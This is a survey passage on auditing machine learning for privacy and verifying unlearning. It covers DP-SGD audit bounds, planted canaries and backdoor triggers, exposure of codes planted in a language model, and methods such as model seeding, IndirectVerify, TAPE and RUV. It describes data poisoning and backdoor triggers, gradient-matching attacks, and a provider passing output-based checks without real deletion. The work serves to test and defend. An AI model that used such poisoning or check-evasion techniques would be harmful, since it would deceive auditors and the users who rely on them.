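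| Training | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for a clipping limit of C/2 | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Examples sampled twice as often | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

Only a figure above 8 reveals a mistake. The newest method found all three mistakes, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method found two, and the oldest found none. Nasr and colleagues also detected a training step with a stated ε of 1.27 but an actual ε of 1.57.

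### Why a low result doesn't prove privacy

An auditor can try only some datasets, records and tests, and a better test might reveal more. In Jagielski and colleagues' table, the network trained with clipping but no noise had a lower bound of 0.42 when its starting weights were random. Nasr and colleagues also tried clipping without noise, on CIFAR-10 with the same C. They planted one image, looked only at the finished models, and found a lower bound of 26.8. The networks and statistics differed, but the bound of 0.42 couldn't show that clipping alone protects privacy.

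The bound of 1.6 for finished models could likewise mean that hiding the intermediate updates protects people, or that the audit was weak. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) planned a sequence of gradients before training and inserted one at every step. Their audit reached the theoretical limit using only the final model, so hiding the updates gave no extra protection in that case. When they inserted gradients at only some steps, the audit usually fell short of the limit, and part of that gap may be real protection.

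A developer can also lower the audit result without improving the guarantee. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that repeatedly removes the examples with the largest gradients, which tend to include planted records. On MNIST, ClipBKD's lower bound dropped from 3.46 to 0, while the proven limit stayed at 10.

They then designed an attack against their own filter. It inserts 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so that they cancel out. The filter removes the larger gradients, so the smaller ones are no longer cancelled and change the model. The lower bound for the whole group was 4.43 without the filter and 27.26 with it. That doesn't violate the limit of 10, which applies to a single record, but it shows that the filter can increase how much a group of records leaks.

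This attacker could insert gradients directly and knew the filter's settings. Modi and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack with planted inputs and failed. The filter may protect against people who can only contribute data, or nobody may yet have found the right records to plant.

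## Whether planted examples can stand for ordinary data

Tests that use planted examples assume that their results also hold for ordinary data. A privacy auditor measures how much a model leaks about planted records to learn how much it leaks about ordinary people. A user whose trigger has stopped working hopes that the model has also forgotten the rest of their photographs. A researcher whose attribution method finds planted examples hopes it will find ordinary ones too.

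### How planted examples differ from ordinary ones

Planted examples share a trigger and usually a wrong label, so they teach a network something that no other examples do, whereas an ordinary photograph of a dog mostly teaches what other photographs already teach. Another survey called *SoK*, published in 2023 on memorisation, notes that people design planted records to resemble rare, atypical data, and that measures based on them generalise less well.

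A small change to a planted record can reverse the result. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a language model to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They planted 64 questions, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit code, and trained the model to give the topic, the name and the code. One version of the question included the code, while the other replaced it with the word "redacted", so the model could produce the code only by associating it with the name and the rest of the question.

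They then hid the code from both models and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how likely each model considered them. Their measure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A true code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, and one ranked 100th has an exposure of 6.64. If the model has learned nothing about the code, the code would typically rank around 5,000th, for an exposure of about 1.

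When the training questions did not show the code, the median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 after 16 appearances. When they did show it, the median stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. That model had learned to copy the code from the question, and when a question contained a different code, it always gave the new one. The results were similar for a model that reads screenshots. Its exposure reached the maximum after four appearances with hidden codes, but was only 1.39 after 128 appearances with visible ones.

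Two auditors could therefore plant the same secret equally often and reach opposite conclusions, and each could be right about some real records. A customer-service reply, for example, may repeat an account number from the customer's message or supply one that the message doesn't contain. A planted record can stand in well only for records that give the model the same kind of task.

A planted record's exposure also depends on the other planted records. In the screenshot model, the median exposure of codes that appeared once rose from 4.11 to 6.99 when Schwarzschild and colleagues added other planted records that appeared 8 or 16 times. Timing also had a large effect, but whether early or late codes had higher exposure depended on the step size. With a constant step size, codes that appeared eight times in the first fifth of the bank model's training had a median exposure of 3.68, compared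 with 13.29 for the last fifth. When the step size shrank during training, the median was 8.76 for the first fifth and 1.32 for the last.

### What a lost trigger implies about the other records

If a company removes a user's whole batch of photographs and retrains from scratch, the trigger no longer working is good evidence that the unmarked photographs were left out too. It is weaker evidence after approximate unlearning, as Wang and colleagues argue in *SMS*, where accuracy fell faster on planted digits than on ordinary ones. Wang, Liu and Tian (2025) similarly report in *TAPE* that the network still classified about 80% of the user's ordinary digits correctly when the trigger success rate had dropped to 0%.

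That figure doesn't show that the user's images still influenced the network, because its accuracy on new test images was also about 80%. To find out whether any influence remained, the researchers would need to compare it with a retrained network, using a measure that is sensitive to individual images.

Conversely, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that unlearning methods that had done well in other evaluations failed to remove the effects of planted data. They recommend using a wider variety of evaluations to avoid false confidence. Xue and colleagues similarly cite work in which a model passed one unlearning check and failed another.

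### Putting the mark in the ordinary records

Model seeding, the remedy proposed in *SMS*, puts the mark in the records that the user wants to check. The user blends a small pattern s, called a seed, into each photograph x:

seeded photograph = (1 − v) × x + v × s

Here v sets the strength of the seed at each pixel, from 0 to 1. In the experiments, the seed was a small picture of a digit in the corner.

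The company trains the network to classify and reconstruct each photograph, using nearly all the same layers for both tasks, and minimises a weighted sum of the two errors. If the user's classifier detects the seed in the network's reconstruction of a seeded photograph, this counts as evidence that the network trained on that photograph.

Wang and colleagues compared seeding with the trigger test of Hu, Salcic and colleagues, marking 0.6% of the training images for each method. They then requested the deletion of several ordinary images and retrained the network without them. The table gives the percentage of checks that detected the mark:

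| Dataset | Seed, before deletion | Seed, after | Trigger, before deletion | Trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 97.7 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| CelebA (faces) | 95.4 | 2.1 | 93.3 | 93.1 |

They count the trigger's survival as a failure, but the trigger should have survived, because the deletion request didn't include the planted examples. The comparison does show that a user who wants to delete a few photographs can't check the deletion with a trigger on other photographs. If a user deletes everything, the paper lists the trigger test as valid for full retraining and for SISA, an exact method that divides the data among several networks and retrains only the affected ones.

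Seed detection also fell to zero after approximate unlearning. Wang and colleagues argue that this is strong evidence that the network has also lost the rest of the photograph. They point out that a label for one of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while reconstruction makes the network encode almost the whole image. But this difference in the amount of information doesn't establish that the parts of the image disappear together. A network could stop reproducing the digit in the corner but still keep what it learned from the dog in the middle.

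The method also works only if the network reproduces seeds from its training data but not new ones. The OpenAI models that saw a code in the input learned to copy any code. A network that became equally good at copying images would reproduce a seed even after retraining without it. The low detection rates after retraining show that this didn't happen here, but it might with a better reconstruction network.

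Training with seeds took 38% to 43% longer than ordinary training. It didn't reduce accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 89.6% with seeds and 89.3% without marks.

### When an unusual signal gives a useful bound

Planted examples are unusual, but a network learns a trigger the same way it learns any other predictive feature. For some purposes, a tester needs a signal that is unusually easy to learn.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue that an attack's average success understates the privacy risk to people whose records are most vulnerable. They used 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure how reliably an attacker could tell whether a given image was in the training data. With the false positive rate limited to 0.1%, the attacker identified 4% of training images on average, but the most vulnerable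 image 99.9% of the time.

Training 20,000 networks is rarely practical, so the researchers gave 500 images random wrong labels and trained only 64 networks. The attacker's success on these planted examples closely matched its success on the most vulnerable natural image. Its success across the 500 most vulnerable natural images was lower, at 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few. Many of the most vulnerable natural images were themselves mislabelled or strange, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. Mislabelled planted examples therefore resemble the ordinary records most at risk, but not typical ones.

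How well planted examples stand for ordinary data depends on the training method. If a method ignores labels, mislabeling an image doesn't make it more vulnerable, so an audit that plants mislabeled images may greatly underestimate the risk. The planted examples also have to differ from one another. If the training set contained hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the network would learn that boats can be on land, and each picture would become less vulnerable.

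*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compares planted and ordinary text in a single pretraining run, with each planted record appearing only once. The Gaussian noise test gave the strongest signal, a planted rare token gave a weaker one, and a standard membership test found no signal in ordinary text. These results fit the view that planted records leak more than typical ones. But the tests also differed in sensitivity, because a tester who knows the exact noise pattern can detect a much fainter trace.

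Whether planted data set an upper or a lower bound depends on the use:

- **Privacy audits.** The leakage of a planted record gives a lower bound on ε, the worst case for the training method. If the planted record is as vulnerable as the most exposed natural one, its leakage is also an estimated upper bound for ordinary records.
- **Dataset detection.** A working trigger gives a lower bound on use, since the model must have trained on at least some marked records. A trigger that doesn't work gives no upper bound, because the model may have learned from the other records without learning the trigger.
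- **Deletion and unlearning.** A trigger that still works gives a lower bound on how much influence remains. A lost trigger would give an upper bound only if the method removed ordinary influence at least as easily. That is doubtful, because several methods in MUBox removed a trigger but left the effects of flipped labels.
- **Data attribution.** A score on planted examples gives neither bound, because a method that finds them well can do worse on ordinary predictions, as Tailor and colleagues found.

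### Checks that plant less, or nothing

IndirectVerify, from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Really Unlearned?*, uses related samples instead of a trigger. The user picks a test image that a network would normally classify correctly and a wrong label for it. The user then makes faint changes to some training images, without changing their labels, so that training on them pushes the network towards the wrong answer. If g is the gradient that would teach the network that answer and h is the average gradient of the altered images, the user minimises

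1 − (g · h) / (length of g × length of h)

This is smallest when the two gradients point the same way. A network trained on the altered images misclassifies the test image. After the company deletes the altered images and retrains, the network should classify the test image correctly, and it did in every case Xu and colleagues tested.

The user had to alter 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, to affect one test image. That is about 50 times as many as each user marked in the main deletion tests of Sommer and colleagues. The network might also give the correct answer even if deletion was incomplete. In the Witches' Brew attack, which also matches gradients, removing a fifth of the planted images along with some clean ones stopped the effect.

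Xu and colleagues also looked for natural pairs, which would require no planting. They took five digits that a simple network had misclassified and used influence functions to find the training image most responsible for each error. One was a 5 misclassified as a 6, and the training images most responsible were 5s that looked like 6s. Removing the most responsible image and retraining corrected the error in all five cases, while removing a random image didn't help. The same procedure failed with a larger network on CIFAR-10.

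The TAPE method compares a model's outputs before and after unlearning, and trains another network to reconstruct the deleted images from the difference. When 20 CIFAR-10 images were deleted using the SISA unlearning method, TAPE detected the deletion 97.4% of the time. It doesn't require planted examples before training, but the user slightly alters the images submitted for deletion to make the change easier to detect.

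Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, compare the internal activity of the original and updated models. Their method, RUV, takes four measurements for each deleted image:

1. how much the set of active units has changed
2. how far the overall pattern of activity has moved
3. how many of the image's nearest neighbours, judged by internal activity, have changed
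4. how much less closely images of the same class surround it

Because any update can change a network's activity, RUV takes the same measurements for an equal number of images that the company kept. It accepts the deletion if at least two of the four changes are larger for the deleted images than for the kept ones, by more than chance would explain.

Across three datasets and six unlearning methods, RUV was right for 98.9% of requests to delete a whole class and 94.9% of requests to delete a sample of images from every class, compared with 93.1% and 89.8% for TAPE. Zhou and colleagues also show that a provider can make a model pass output-based checks without changing the model's internal representations.

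These accuracy figures count RUV as correct whenever it accepts a model on which the company really ran one of the six methods. Four of those methods are approximate, and the test doesn't check whether they removed as much influence as retraining would. RUV can also miss incomplete deletion. When a company retrained after removing only three quarters of the images it was asked to delete, RUV still accepted 84.2% of class deletions and 64.7% of sample deletions.

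The checks also require different kinds of access:

| Check | Preparation before training | Access needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger test | Triggers and wrong labels on some records | Predicted labels |
| Model seeding | Seeds in ordinary records, and a second training task | Reconstructed images |
| IndirectVerify | Faint changes to many records, and knowledge of the network's design | Predicted labels |
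| TAPE | None | Outputs from both models, and gradients from the original |
| RUV | None | Internal activity of both models, and examples of retained and reference data |

A regulator could perhaps make a company provide the access that TAPE and RUV need, but a user of a photo service usually has only the predicted labels.

### The cost of teaching a model mistakes

Most triggers work by teaching a model to give wrong answers. In the *TAPE* experiments, planting them lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 81.6% to 79.1%. In *SMS*, planting triggers in 0.6% of the images had almost no effect. A fainter trigger may reduce accuracy more, because the training set then contains nearly identical images with different labels. When Wang and colleagues reduced the trigger to a fifth of its strength, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.6%, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

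The security risk is probably more serious than the lost accuracy, and Xu and colleagues argue that it will stop companies from letting users add backdoors. IndirectVerify also teaches the model a mistake, but is designed to limit the mistake to one chosen image. In the bank experiment, every planted question kept its correct topic, so the model memorised codes without learning to misclassify questions.

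Researchers can discard a test model once they have measured it. A company that plants triggers in a model it sells would have to retrain the model without them or rely on an approximate unlearning method, which may be the method it was testing.
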